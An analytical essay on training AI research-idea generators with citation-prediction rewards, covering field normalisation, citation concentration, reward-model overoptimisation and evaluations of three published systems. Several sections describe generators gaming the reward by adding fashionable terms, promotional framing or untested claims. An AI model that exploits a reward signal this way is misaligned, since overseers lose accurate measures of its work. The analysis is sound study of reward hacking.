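Suppose one field publishes 1,000 papers a year and another publishes 50,000, neither is growing, and every paper cites 20 recent papers from its own field. Suppose also that the logarithms of the citation counts follow the same bell curve in both fields, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The top tenth of papers then receive 47% of the citations, close to the "almost half" that Bornmann and Leydesdorff found in real data.

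| | Small field | Large field |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Citations they give | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average citations per paper | 20 | 20 |
| Papers with more than 400 citations | 1 | about 50 |
| Level that one paper a year exceeds | about 400 | about 1,350 |

An author gains nothing on average by moving to the larger field. The chance of passing 400 citations is one in a thousand in both. The larger field has a higher record because it has fifty times as many papers. A list of the most-cited papers in all of science will therefore come mostly from large fields, even if their papers are no better.

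If the small field grows by 10% a year and authors cite only papers from the year before, 1,100 new papers make 22,000 citations to 1,000 older ones, and the average rises to 22 citations per paper. If authors cite papers that are five years old, the average rises to 32, because the field has grown by 61% in the meantime. Growth therefore matters more for lifetime citation counts than for the two-year window that Althouse and colleagues studied. The field would need about 41 years to reach 50,000 papers a year, and the average would stay at 32 during that time while the ceiling more than tripled.

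Citation counts also rise because authors cite more. Between 1994 and 2004, the average reference list in Althouse and colleagues' data grew from 22 entries to 32, which accounts for the rise of about 2.6% a year in the average impact factor. *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that reference lists had been doubling in length about every 30 years in all five fields it examined. Articles in ecology and astronomy had around 50 references, twice as many as articles in the other three fields. As a result of longer reference lists, a paper needs more citations than it once did to be among the top 5%, which *Science of science* (2022) calls citation inflation.

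### Normalising by field

Researchers who study citation data usually correct for these differences with field normalisation. The most common formula is a ratio:

normalised score = the paper's citations ÷ the average for papers of the same field and year

Dividing a paper's citations by its field's average removes differences in citation habits. A mathematics paper with 6 citations in a field that averages 3 scores 2.0, and a cell biology paper with 20 citations in a field that averages 25 scores 0.8. The ratio does not remove the effect of field size on the top papers. In the invented fields above, the best paper scores about 20 in the small field and about 67 in the large one.

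Percentile ranks reduce that difference, because both papers are in the top 0.1% of their fields, but they hide the size of the lead.

Both methods need someone to decide which field a paper belongs to. Suppose a paper that uses machine learning to predict protein structures has 20 citations. If computer science papers average 10 citations and biology papers average 25, the paper scores 2.0 as computer science and 0.8 as biology. Counting it half in each field gives 1.4, but the equal split is arbitrary. If fields are defined as narrowly as "training methods for reasoning models", a paper gets no credit for choosing a subject that many people turned out to need, and choosing a subject well is a large part of what an idea generator is supposed to learn.

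Weighting each citation by the length of the reference list it comes from avoids the need to draw field boundaries. A citation from an ecology paper with 50 references then counts 1/50, and one from a paper with 25 references counts 1/25. The correction depends on the citing papers, so a paper between two fields doesn't need a field label. The method works properly only if the list length includes just the references that the database covers. None of the three idea-generation systems uses it.

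### Large fields and their established papers

In the invented fields, size changed the maximum but left each group's share of the citations alone. Real fields seem to behave differently. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, which the Web of Science sorts into 241 subjects. As a subject published more papers per year, citations concentrated on the papers that already had the most. Their example is electrical and electronic engineering:

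| Papers published in the year | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Citations to the top 1% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| Citations to the bottom half | 43.7% | just over 20% | just over 20% |

In subjects with about 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited papers on average received as many citations each year as the year before. Yearly citations fell by about 17% a year for papers just outside the top 1%, and by close to a quarter for those at the top-5% mark and below.

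New papers were less likely to ever reach the top 0.1% by citations when their subject published more papers that year. Among papers from 1980 that did reach it, the estimated median time to get there was nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a subject with 100,000. Chu and Evans also used a disruption measure, which is positive when later papers tend to cite a paper without citing the work it built on. They estimated that 49% of papers are disruptive in this sense when a subject publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 13% when it publishes 100,000.

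One explanation is that readers with too much to read fall back on papers they already know and judge new work by its relation to them, which pushes authors to frame their work in terms of those papers. Another is that when new ideas arrive too fast, they compete for attention before any can spread through the field.

Age is the main rival explanation to size, since most fields grow as they get older and may have settled on good foundations. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tested this with the year-to-year stability of each subject's 50 most-cited papers. A tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive years' rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing, and the effect of size remained when they controlled for the year. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. When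 the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%, so the change is not only due to younger researchers having different habits.

Some of the stability in the rankings may come from larger citation counts alone, though. Two papers that can expect 10 and 12 citations a year will swap places by luck about one year in three, while two that can expect 500 and 600 will almost never do so. Top papers in large fields have larger counts, so their order would look more settled even if readers behaved as they do in small fields. This objection doesn't apply to the concentration of citations or the slimmer chances of new papers. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes, and that progress may now happen in specialities smaller than their 241 subjects.

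If successes in the largest fields appear within a year, reward model labels based on early citations will catch most of them, and the late recognition discussed in the previous section is mainly a problem in smaller fields. But the labels can't record papers that would have spread slowly and never got the chance. Tong and colleagues also prompt their generator with highly cited papers, and one of Li and Jacobson's two source papers always comes from the top 1%, so every idea starts at least partly from the kind of paper that already gets most of the attention.

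### Three ways of handling fields in training

Tong and colleagues use the strictest control, pairing papers within the same arXiv subcategory, but citation habits can still differ within a subcategory. The machine learning subcategory, for example, includes both proofs in learning theory and reports on large language models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that finer groups might give better pairs.

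Their filter also favours fields that cite heavily. The two counts must differ by at least 8, so at least one paper in each pair needs 8 or more citations. Under the bell-curve assumption above, 81% of random pairs include such a paper in a subcategory that averages 20 citations, but only 30% do in one that averages 5. The judge therefore gets fewer examples per paper from subcategories with low counts.

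Kale and colleagues use the same class boundaries for every subfield. If one subfield averages 10 citations a year and another averages 2.5, about 17% of papers in the first would reach the 15 a year needed for the High class, compared with about 2% in the second. A paper cited more often than 95% of papers in its subfield would be High in the first and Medium in the second. Kale and colleagues name field norms as one reason citations are an imperfect measure of impact, but they don't correct for these norms in their labels.

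Li and Jacobson distrusted the available field labels and left the predictor to infer a paper's field from its text. They also chose not to normalise by calendar year because yearly averages are unreliable for recent papers. Instead, they expected the network to learn the trend from publication dates.

A citation forecast can reasonably include a field's size and citation habits, since they affect the count. As a result, when Li and Jacobson listed the 20 papers from April 2025 to April 2026 with the highest predicted citations, all 20 were about AI models, and most were reports on new ones such as Qwen3 and Kimi K2. The forecast may well prove right, since AI research is large and growing fast. But a high predicted count doesn't show whether a paper's idea is good or its field is busy.

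### Ideas that leave their field

Matching papers by field controls only the training examples. What happens during generation depends on how alike the competing ideas are, and here the order of the three systems changes:

| System | Field control in training | What the competing ideas share |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Same subcategory and similar date | One source paper |
| Kale and colleagues | None within computer science | One research goal |
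| Li and Jacobson | None | Two source papers from one broad field |

Kale and colleagues' four ideas share a goal, so they all get the same advantage, if any, from the goal's subfield, and subtracting the group's average during training removes that advantage. An idea can still gain by importing a method from a busier subfield, such as adding a language model to a database problem. Li and Jacobson's 32 candidates likewise share the same two sources, but if one is about databases and the other about language models, a candidate can lean towards either.

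Tong and colleagues' generator has the most freedom, because its prompt lets it leave the original paper's task and apply the ideas "to other tasks or domains" or introduce entirely new problems. Eight ideas that start from one machine learning paper could therefore include one on hospital records and one on pure mathematics, and the judge has never trained on a pair from such different fields.

The judge is asked which of the two papers has the higher citation count, which makes this worse. Suppose two ideas are equally good by the standards of their own fields, but one field averages four times as many citations as the other. On the same bell-curve assumption, the paper from the heavily citing field would have more citations 79% of the time. A judge that always picked that field would usually be right, and the idea from it would win all seven of its comparisons against ideas from the other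 field. Training would then reinforce switching to the heavily citing field.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge in a field it hardly knew, using 160 pairs of papers from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. They describe the field as absent from the training data, although the arXiv papers included a small amount of quantitative biology. The papers in each pair came from the same subdiscipline, and one had at least four times as many citations as the other. The scoring was the same as in the main test.

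| Judge | arXiv, before training | arXiv, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 69.7% | 82.7% | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| 4 billion parameters | 58.1% | 77.3% | 53.1% | 56.3% |

The larger judge's accuracy dropped from 82.7% to 70.6% on the biology pairs, even though their citation gaps were wide, with a median of 134. Some of the drop isn't due to training, since the untrained model also did worse on biology. The gain from training better measures what carried over. It fell from 13 points to 5.6 for the larger judge and from 19.2 to 3.1 for the smaller one.

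In a test of this size, 3.1 points is a difference of five pairs, which could easily be due to chance. All eight models the group tried improved on biology, so something general does seem to transfer. But the generator's reward came from the smaller judge, which learned almost nothing from arXiv that helped it with biology.

Even this test never has the judge compare papers from different fields, though the judge may have to do so during generation. Tong and colleagues could check for a preference between fields with data they already have, by pairing papers with the same percentile rank in two different subcategories. A judge with no such preference would choose each field about half the time.

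## What a generator maximising predicted citations should come to favour

Choosing ideas by predicted citations also changes the quality and topics of the chosen ideas, along with anything else that varies with the score. A short formula gives the size of each change if the quantities roughly follow bell curves.

Let *R* be an idea's reward and *Q* its quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average of the ideas that a generator writes for one prompt. If the two have a correlation of *ρ* (rho), then:

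*Q* = *ρR* + √(1 − *ρ*²) × *E*

Here *E* is the part of quality that is unrelated to the reward. Choosing ideas by their reward leaves *E* at its average, which is zero. An idea whose reward is *z* standard deviations above average therefore has an average gain in quality of:

*ρ* × *z*

The best of 32 ideas has an average *z* of about 2.07. Suppose the reward has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and 0.7 with the popularity of an idea's topic:

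| | Correlation with the reward | Average gain, in standard deviations | Share of candidates that an idea with this gain would beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.3 | 0.6 | 73% |
| Popularity | 0.7 | 1.4 | 93% |

These correlations are illustrative, although Li and Jacobson's accuracy and the REF's chemistry grades together imply a similar correlation for quality, 0.35. The reward selects an idea that is better than the average candidate, but the idea's advantage in popularity is more than twice its advantage in quality. The formula also applies to properties that lower the score. If careful qualification had a correlation of −0.2 with the reward, the chosen idea would be 0.4 standard deviations less careful than the average candidate, even though nobody intended to discourage caution.

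The gains are relative to the spread among the candidates. If a generator's 32 ideas differ in quality only a quarter as much as published papers do, a gain of 0.6 is 0.15 on the scale of published papers. The popularity gain shrinks in the same way when the candidates share a topic, as Kale and colleagues' four ideas for one goal largely do.

The gains grow slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 1,000 has an average *z* of 3.24, which would raise the gains to 1.0 for quality and 2.3 for popularity. Reinforcement learning can increase them much more, because each round starts from a generator that earlier rounds have shifted.

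### When stronger optimisation lowers quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that optimising a chatbot too hard against a reward model can make its answers worse, whereas the formula implies that quality keeps rising with the reward, however hard developers optimise. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. When they optimised a generator against a small model, that model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

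For best-of-*n* selection, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = *d* × (*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised generator's output probabilities have moved from the original's. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = *α* ÷ 2*β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

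A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, except that one text in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 standard deviations to its score:

| Candidates | Average reward of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 |

Few batches of 32 contain the phrase, but 63% of batches of 1,000 do. In those batches, the winner is almost always a text with the phrase, though its quality may be ordinary.

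The damage comes from rare but large errors. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), harder optimisation keeps helping as long as extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, it stops helping and eventually does harm. Earlier work usually assumed that the errors are unrelated to the goal, which is unlikely for citations, since a paper's popularity and quality surely influence each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found the same kind of failure when extreme values of both the goal and the error are rare. They also constructed a case with frequent extreme errors in which optimising too hard does harm.

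Reward models probably make their largest errors on texts unlike their training data. In real abstracts, mentioning a popular method, a new benchmark, free code or a surprising result may each have attracted more citations, but few abstracts mention all four. A generator can put all four in every abstract, and the reward model, having seen hardly any such papers, may add up the advantages. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of failure extremal Goodhart and warns that developers may see no sign of it while optimisation is weak.

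More training data raises the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. The best true score that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, training on ten times Tong and colleagues' 720,341 pairs would raise the peak by only about 8%. The rule still held, slightly less closely, when random errors reversed about a third of the labels, so luck in citation counts may do limited damage.

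In that experiment, though, the model that labelled the data also supplied the ground truth. In an idea generator's training data, the labels come from citing authors, so more pairs would help the reward model predict citations but would not make citations a better measure of quality.

### What citation predictors respond to

Hull and Bihlo traced which words most influenced their model's forecasts. Titles and abstracts mattered far more than the body of an article. Empty phrases such as "In this article we" lowered the forecast, while words such as "moreover" often raised it a little. Authors' names had a consistent effect only for the most prominent researchers.

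Removing the titles lowered one model's correlation with citations only from 0.787 to 0.782, and removing the abstracts lowered it only to 0.777. The rest of an article apparently contains much the same information. A generated idea has no article behind it, so the reward model has to rely entirely on the title and abstract, which are the easiest parts to polish. Reinforcement learning automates what Hull and Bihlo call "citation hacking", in which authors could use predictors to change their style and score better without improving the science.

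Cao and colleagues changed one feature at a time in 20 computer science papers. Changing the journal or conference moved the forecasts most, while changing the authors had a much smaller effect. The effects of the publication year and the references varied from model to model. A generated idea has no journal or authors, so a second test, which changed the abstracts of the same papers, is more relevant. The table shows the change in the number of citations forecast after five years:

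| Change to the abstract | Smaller version of the predictor | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first sentence | −119 | −48 |
| Replace it with generic text | −106 | −59 |
| Replace it with another paper's abstract | −94 | −35 |
| Shuffle the sentences | +16 | −1 |

The predictor clearly responds to what an abstract contains, but hardly to the order of its sentences. A reward model like this would do little to train a generator to make each step of an argument follow from the one before. However, twenty papers are a small sample, and a shuffled abstract still contains all the facts.

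In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) had two of Google's Gemma models summarise computer science papers and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal activity into recognisable concepts. A simple classifier used these concepts to tell papers in the most-cited quarter from those in the least-cited quarter, and was right 65 to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The useful concepts included surveys and reviews, and the names of popular technologies such as big data and cloud computing. McCoubrey and colleagues suggest that such papers are easier to find, partly because researchers search for those names.

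Tong and colleagues tested whether their judges could also recognise papers that attract attention online. They used scores from Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents. In each of 599 pairs of arXiv papers, one paper scored at least 96 points higher than the other and at least twice as high.

| Judge | Before training on citations | After |
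|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 billion parameters | 70.5% | 82.6% |

Tong and colleagues present this as evidence that the judges' understanding of scientific value carries over to other measures, but it is at least as good evidence that training on citations teaches a judge to recognise popularity. The smaller judge, which supplied the generator's reward, gained 12.2 points here and 14.1 points on the conference review scores, so it seems to have learned something about both value and popularity. The two tests use different papers, so comparing the gains can't show which it learned more about. A better test would use pairs in which the paper with the better reviews got less attention.

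Online attention is partly associated with citations. *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (2025) reports more citations for papers mentioned on X, but fewer for those mentioned on Facebook or in videos. Attention may lead to citations, or good papers may attract both.

### Six preferences to expect

These results, together with the way researchers cite, suggest six preferences that a generator would acquire. Some of them are desirable.

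A generator maximising predicted citations should first come to favour crowded and rising topics, because large, heavily citing fields produce most of the highest counts and a paper's topic is among the easiest things to tell from its abstract. This preference is partly justified, since a result on a busy topic has more potential users. But a citation count doesn't measure how much later the result would have appeared without the paper. If five groups are about to publish the same improvement, the first may collect 200 citations for a result that everyone would have had within months, while an unusual paper with 40 citations may have brought its result forward by ten years. Neither abstract shows this difference, so the reward will push generators towards work that others are already doing.

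It is harder to learn which topics are still rising. Ajith and colleagues forecast how topics' shares of research would change. Forecasts that extended recent citation trends had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual changes in individual topics, but they were so far off on the size of the changes that predicting the average change would have had a smaller squared error. A reward model trained on papers up to 2024 would reward the topics that were rising then, and without retraining it would keep rewarding them after researchers had moved on.

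A generator should also favour reusable methods, datasets and benchmarks, since everyone who reports a score on a benchmark has a reason to cite it. It is usually clear from the abstract when a paper introduces one. This preference most deserves its reward, because these citations mostly reflect actual use. But researchers in a field tend to settle on a few benchmarks, and the abstracts for the ones they ignore may look much like the abstracts for the ones they adopt. A generator could therefore learn to propose benchmarks all the time without learning which ones a field needs.

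Surveys attract citations too. Unlike Kale and colleagues, Tong and colleagues describe no step to remove them from the training data.

Ease of adoption is also a virtue. Researchers can spend an afternoon trying a method that runs on ordinary computers, while a ten-year study of diet needs a large team and a lot of money. Part of this is visible in the text, for example in the claim that a method needs no retraining, though a generator can easily make such claims without testing them. Favouring ideas that are easy to adopt would also steer generators away from slow or expensive research, even on important questions.

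Surprising claims may attract citations, although the evidence that less reliable findings are cited more is disputed. Tong and colleagues' judge could learn to prefer surprising claims more easily than Kale and colleagues' reward model, because abstracts can include results and the reward model is never given them. Researchers learn something from a surprising finding that holds up, but surprise in an untested idea often just means that the hypothesis is unlikely to be true.

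Framing and the names of technologies are the easiest features for a generator to change. The training texts omit authors' names, but a generator can still add "agentic" to a title without changing the study. *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation* (2026) found that patent applications with more promotional words later received more citations but were less likely to be granted or to change owners. They also scored higher on a measure of novelty, so some of the enthusiasm may have been justified. Clear writing helps readers, but a reward signal for ideas is faulty if it favours one wording of the same idea over another.

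Finally, a generator should come to favour ideas that other researchers can take up quickly, because the labels of recent papers count only early citations. A paper's text indicates quick uptake indirectly, through fast-moving topics and familiar combinations of ideas. This preference is a fault only if the aim is long-term impact.

### What an idea cannot show

Citations also depend on how well researchers carried out the work. Two groups can start from the same idea, and one may publish a careful study with a clear result while the other's samples are too small to show anything. The first paper will probably get more citations.

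A generated idea cannot show any of this, because no study exists yet. Removing reported results from the training texts, as Kale and colleagues did, keeps a generator from raising its score by inventing results, but their labels still reflect the quality of the execution. The reward model is therefore trained to predict differences in citations that may have nothing to do with the idea. If more careful groups tend to choose certain topics, the model may score those topics higher even though the extra citations came from the care.

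Training on published papers also hides failures. Researchers often abandon a study that doesn't work, and nobody can cite a paper that nobody wrote. Compare two invented ideas:

| | Chance that the study works | Citations if it works | Average citations per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold idea | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Modest idea | 80% | 30 | 24 |

If researchers publish only the studies that work, and a bold idea that works earns 100 citations while a modest one earns 30, a reward model trained on published papers will score the bold idea higher. But a laboratory that can run only one study would get more citations, on average, from the modest idea if it is much more likely to work. The reward estimates how many citations a study would get if it succeeded, but a laboratory choosing a project also needs to know how likely success is.

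Text about a project could reveal some of that. A proposal that specifies its data, controls and number of participants is easier to assess than one that promises a "unified framework". But abstracts seldom include these details, so training on abstracts does little to teach a generator to work them out.

### Limits on optimisation and mixed rewards

Developers can stop training early or penalise the generator for moving too far from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that the two had much the same effect. The true score depended on how far the generator had moved, with or without a penalty, although they caution that this result may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues recommend a limit on the KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Li and Jacobson's best-of-32 selection moves the output by a KL divergence of only 2.5, which makes their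 method the most cautious of the three. Kale and colleagues' top class also acts as a limit, because no idea can score above it.

Such limits prevent the worst failures but don't change how strongly the reward favours popularity over quality. In the opening example, choosing from four ideas instead of 32 would halve both the gain in popularity, from 1.4 to 0.7, and the gain in quality, from 0.6 to 0.3.

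Changing that balance requires a different reward. The next table adds an invented quality judge, a model whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, 0.1 with popularity and 0.2 with predicted citations. It assumes that quality and popularity are unrelated and shows the average gains from the best of 32:

| Reward | Gain in quality | Gain in popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted citations | 0.6 | 1.4 |
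| Quality judge | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Equal mix of the two | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Predicted citations with popularity subtracted | 0.9 | 0 |
| Equal mix of quality judge and predicted citations with popularity subtracted | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Adding raw predicted citations to the quality judge increases popularity a lot but barely improves quality. Subtracting popularity first makes the citation signal more useful, and the combination in the last row does best.

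In practice, developers would need a measure of popularity, such as the number of recent papers on similar topics. This would also penalise topics that are popular for good reasons, and a generator might learn to avoid the penalty by describing a fashionable idea in unusual words. The quality judge would also have weaknesses, such as the preference for complex language found in ChatGPT.

Using several reward models at once would help less than it does for chatbots. Aouad and colleagues cite research showing that such groups reduce over-optimisation. If the models make different mistakes, an output that one scores too highly is unlikely to be scored too highly by all of them. But reward models trained on the same citations would all score popular topics higher, and averaging their scores would preserve that bias.

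Chatbot developers can also collect new human comparisons of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, this slows over-optimisation, although each round helps less than the one before. New citations take years to arrive, so the equivalent for an idea generator would be to have experts regularly compare its ideas with the original model's, and to stop training when their preference for the new ideas stops growing.

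## What trained generators have produced so far

Tong and colleagues, Kale and colleagues, and Li and Jacobson have each published evaluations and sample ideas that give a first check on the preferences predicted in the previous section. All three groups relied on language models as evaluators, so their results reflect other models' ratings of the ideas, not how many citations the ideas would earn.

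### Judging ideas with the reward's own question

Tong and colleagues tested their generators on 400 highly cited papers from 2025. Half came from the same months as the training papers and half from August to December. The trained generator and the original model each proposed one follow-up idea per paper, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-5 voted on which was better. The group also trained a generator with an untrained judge as the reward model, to see how much the citation data contributed.

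| Generator | Reward model | Wins over the original, January–July papers | Wins, August–December papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | Judge trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30 billion parameters | Same judge, untrained | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | Judge trained on citations | 76.5% | 76.0% |

Most of the improvement came without citation data. The generator won 73% of comparisons when its reward was an ordinary language model's guess of which idea would be cited more. Training that model on citations added 8.5 points, or 17 comparisons out of 200, which is close to what chance could produce. The gain was 25 comparisons on the later papers, so it is probably real.

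The group reports no direct comparison of the two 30-billion-parameter generators, but the result can be estimated from their win rates against the original model, using the assumption behind chess ratings. The generator trained with the citation judge won 81.5% of the time, which is odds of 4.4 to 1, and the other won 73%, which is 2.7 to 1. The first should therefore beat the second at odds of 4.4 to 2.7, or 62% of the time. The same calculation for the later papers gives 67%.

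The three voting models received the same prompt as the reward model, so they too picked the idea they predicted would be cited more. Because they were larger models from other developers, the high win rate shows that the generator did more than exploit quirks of one small judge. But a preference shared by most language models, such as one for fashionable terms, would raise both the reward and the win rate. In defense of the panel, Tong and colleagues note that it picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, though those pairs had wide citation gaps.

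The group also compared the 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas with those of the three voting models. On the January–July papers, the generator won 30.3% of these comparisons on average before training and 54.2% after. The trained version won 61.0% against GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. If models tend to vote for ideas in their own style, these figures understate the trained generator's performance, because each rival was also a voter.

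### The same ideas, four times the pass rate

Kale and colleagues used a less circular test. For each of 7,472 research goals, an evaluator read the goal, the idea from the real paper, that paper's citation class and a generated idea. It had to decide whether the generated idea would contribute at least as much to science as the real one, and to answer no if unsure.

| Evaluator | Original model | After learning from real ideas | After reinforcement learning |
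|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

Reinforcement learning came out ahead with every evaluator, which makes the ranking fairly credible. The pass rates are less reliable, because the evaluators passed anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of the same ideas. With one lenient evaluator and one strict one, the majority verdict mostly matches GPT-4o's, so the 51.7% majority pass rate is weak evidence of how many ideas are good.

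The group also weighted each success by the real paper's citation class, from 1 point for Very low to 5 for Very high, and reports an average of 0.76 for the final generator. The group's formula would give at least 0.93, even if all 3,860 successes came from goals whose papers were in the Very low class. Because the reported average is too low, the plain percentages are safer to use.

The evaluators were told to fail vague ideas, which favours detailed ones. Kale and colleagues describe the final generator's ideas as more concrete, with clearer modules and procedures, but nobody checked whether the details would work.

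### Predicted impact against a language model's choice

Li and Jacobson ran the most informative test, because they compared selection by predicted impact with a plausible alternative. Each of 300 trials, in computer science, physics and mathematics, began with one old, influential paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 then combined it with a recent paper to write ideas for three versions of the system:

| Version | Choice of the recent paper | Choice of the final idea |
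|---|---|---|
| Predictor | From the top 5% by predicted PageRank | Highest predicted impact among 32 |
| Language model | From the top 5% by Haiku's own ratings | Haiku's pick among 32 |
| No selection | At random from the field | The only idea written |

GPT-5.4 compared the final ideas in pairs without being told which version had produced them. It scored each idea from 1 to 10 on novelty, technical soundness, significance and clarity, then picked a winner or declared a tie. It judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

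| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor against no selection | 48.3% | 36.0% | 15.7% |
| Predictor against language model | 22.0% | 62.0% | 16.0% |
| Language model against no selection | 69.7% | 16.0% | 14.3% |

Selecting ideas by predicted impact beat not selecting, by 145 wins to 108, but lost heavily to a cheap language model choosing among its own ideas. The paper's abstract gives only the favourable result, as a ratio of 4 to 3, although the text discusses the loss.

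The scores on the four criteria show what each kind of selection improved:

| Average gain over no selection, in points | Novelty | Technical soundness | Significance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.82 | +0.24 |
| Language model | +0.69 | +1.10 | +1.22 | +0.86 |

GPT-5.4 rated the ideas the predictor chose as more significant, but no more novel or sound. The margins of error rule out a gain of more than about 0.2 points in either novelty or soundness. The selection formula implies this pattern if predicted impact correlates with significance and hardly at all with the other two. Li and Jacobson reach a similar conclusion, calling the predictor's signal "real but partial".

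Haiku won partly because of the experiment's design. Its instructions for picking an idea listed the same four criteria as GPT-5.4's instructions for judging it, and both prompts warned against rewarding buzzwords and length. Haiku therefore chose ideas by nearly the same standard as the judge, while the predictor used a different one. Li and Jacobson add that language models trained on similar text have similar preferences. Haiku's win doesn't show that its choices would be cited more. It is harder to explain by the design why the predictor's choices were no sounder than the unselected ideas, because those ideas had no such advantage.

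The test also can't separate the effect of choosing the recent paper from the effect of choosing among 32 ideas. The higher significance score may come from starting with a paper on a busier subject. There is a hint of this in a second analysis, where the predictor scored its own selection higher than the unselected idea in all 300 trials. If the choice of recent paper made no difference, the unselected idea would be like a 33rd draw from the same pool and would score highest in about nine of the 300 trials. It never did, so the choice of paper must also have raised the predicted score. A fourth version, with a selected recent paper but only one idea, would show how much of the gain comes from each step.

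The PageRank predictor probably scored the 32 candidates, since Li and Jacobson filtered both source papers by PageRank and call it their primary measure of long-term influence. That predictor ranks real papers less accurately than the citation predictor, and choosing from 32 candidates helps less when the scores are noisier. A repeat with the citation predictor might do better against Haiku, or it might just favour popular subjects more strongly. Li and Jacobson also expect a selector that combines the predictor with a language model to beat either alone, but they haven't tested one.

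### How much a model's verdict is worth

Win rates like these mean little if the judges can't recognise a good idea. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, model judges scored versions of the same idea with extra substance, with the substance removed or with a logical flaw added. They gave the stronger version the higher score in only 50% of pairs, counting ties as failures. When the weaker version was also presented persuasively, the stronger one scored higher 55% of the time. A trained add-on that points out stylistic features to the judge raised these figures to 76% and 90%, but none of the three groups used anything like it.

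Language models used as judges may also prefer different ideas than researchers do. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained generators on individual raters' preferences instead of citations. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and a separate reward model was trained on each rater's scores. A reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas the other would prefer about 75% of the time. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings were correct between 46% and 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Two people can't represent all researchers, but the result is a reason to doubt that a panel of models can stand in for them.

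The same study is the only one in this group of experiments in which people judged ideas from trained generators. The two researchers each compared 30 pairs of ideas, one from the generator tailored to them and one from GPT-4.1, and preferred their own generator's idea in 19 and 17 pairs. Choosing at random would produce a combined total of 36 or more out of 60 about 8% of the time.

*HindSight*, from March 2026, scores ideas by comparing them with later papers instead of using judges. An ordinary language model wrote 200 ideas using knowledge up to mid-2023, and a program looked for close matches among 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea with no match scored zero. Any other idea received the score of its best match, with 60% of the weight on citations and 40% on publication at a leading conference. For the 100 ideas written with the help of a literature search, these scores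 had a correlation of −0.29 with novelty as rated by a language model, and −0.23 with impact as predicted by that model. For the other 100 ideas, the correlations were weaker and could be due to chance. These results are a reason for caution about model judges, but a limited one, because citations probably contributed little to most scores. The median score of the first group was 0.403, almost exactly what publication at a leading conference earns by itself.

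### Reading the published ideas

Tong and colleagues publish three pairs of ideas with a summary of each voter's reasons. The trained generator won all nine votes, though the group chose which examples to include.

One pair of ideas starts from a paper arguing that reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly sharpens what a model can already do and narrows the range of answers it explores. The original model proposed changing the model before reinforcement learning so that it starts with more varied answers. The trained generator proposed adding a bonus, during reinforcement learning, for promising answers to which the model assigns a low probability. Gemini 3 Pro called the bonus more elegant and "better-branded". GLM-5 preferred it as "lower-friction", reasoning that researchers adopt and cite changes to a reward more quickly than methods that require retraining. GPT-5.2 also judged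 it easier to adopt.

These are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they don't address whether the method would work. According to the trained generator's abstract, the method "reduces answer-level entropy", meaning that the final answers become less varied. This seems to conflict with the aim of widening exploration, and none of the summaries mentions it.

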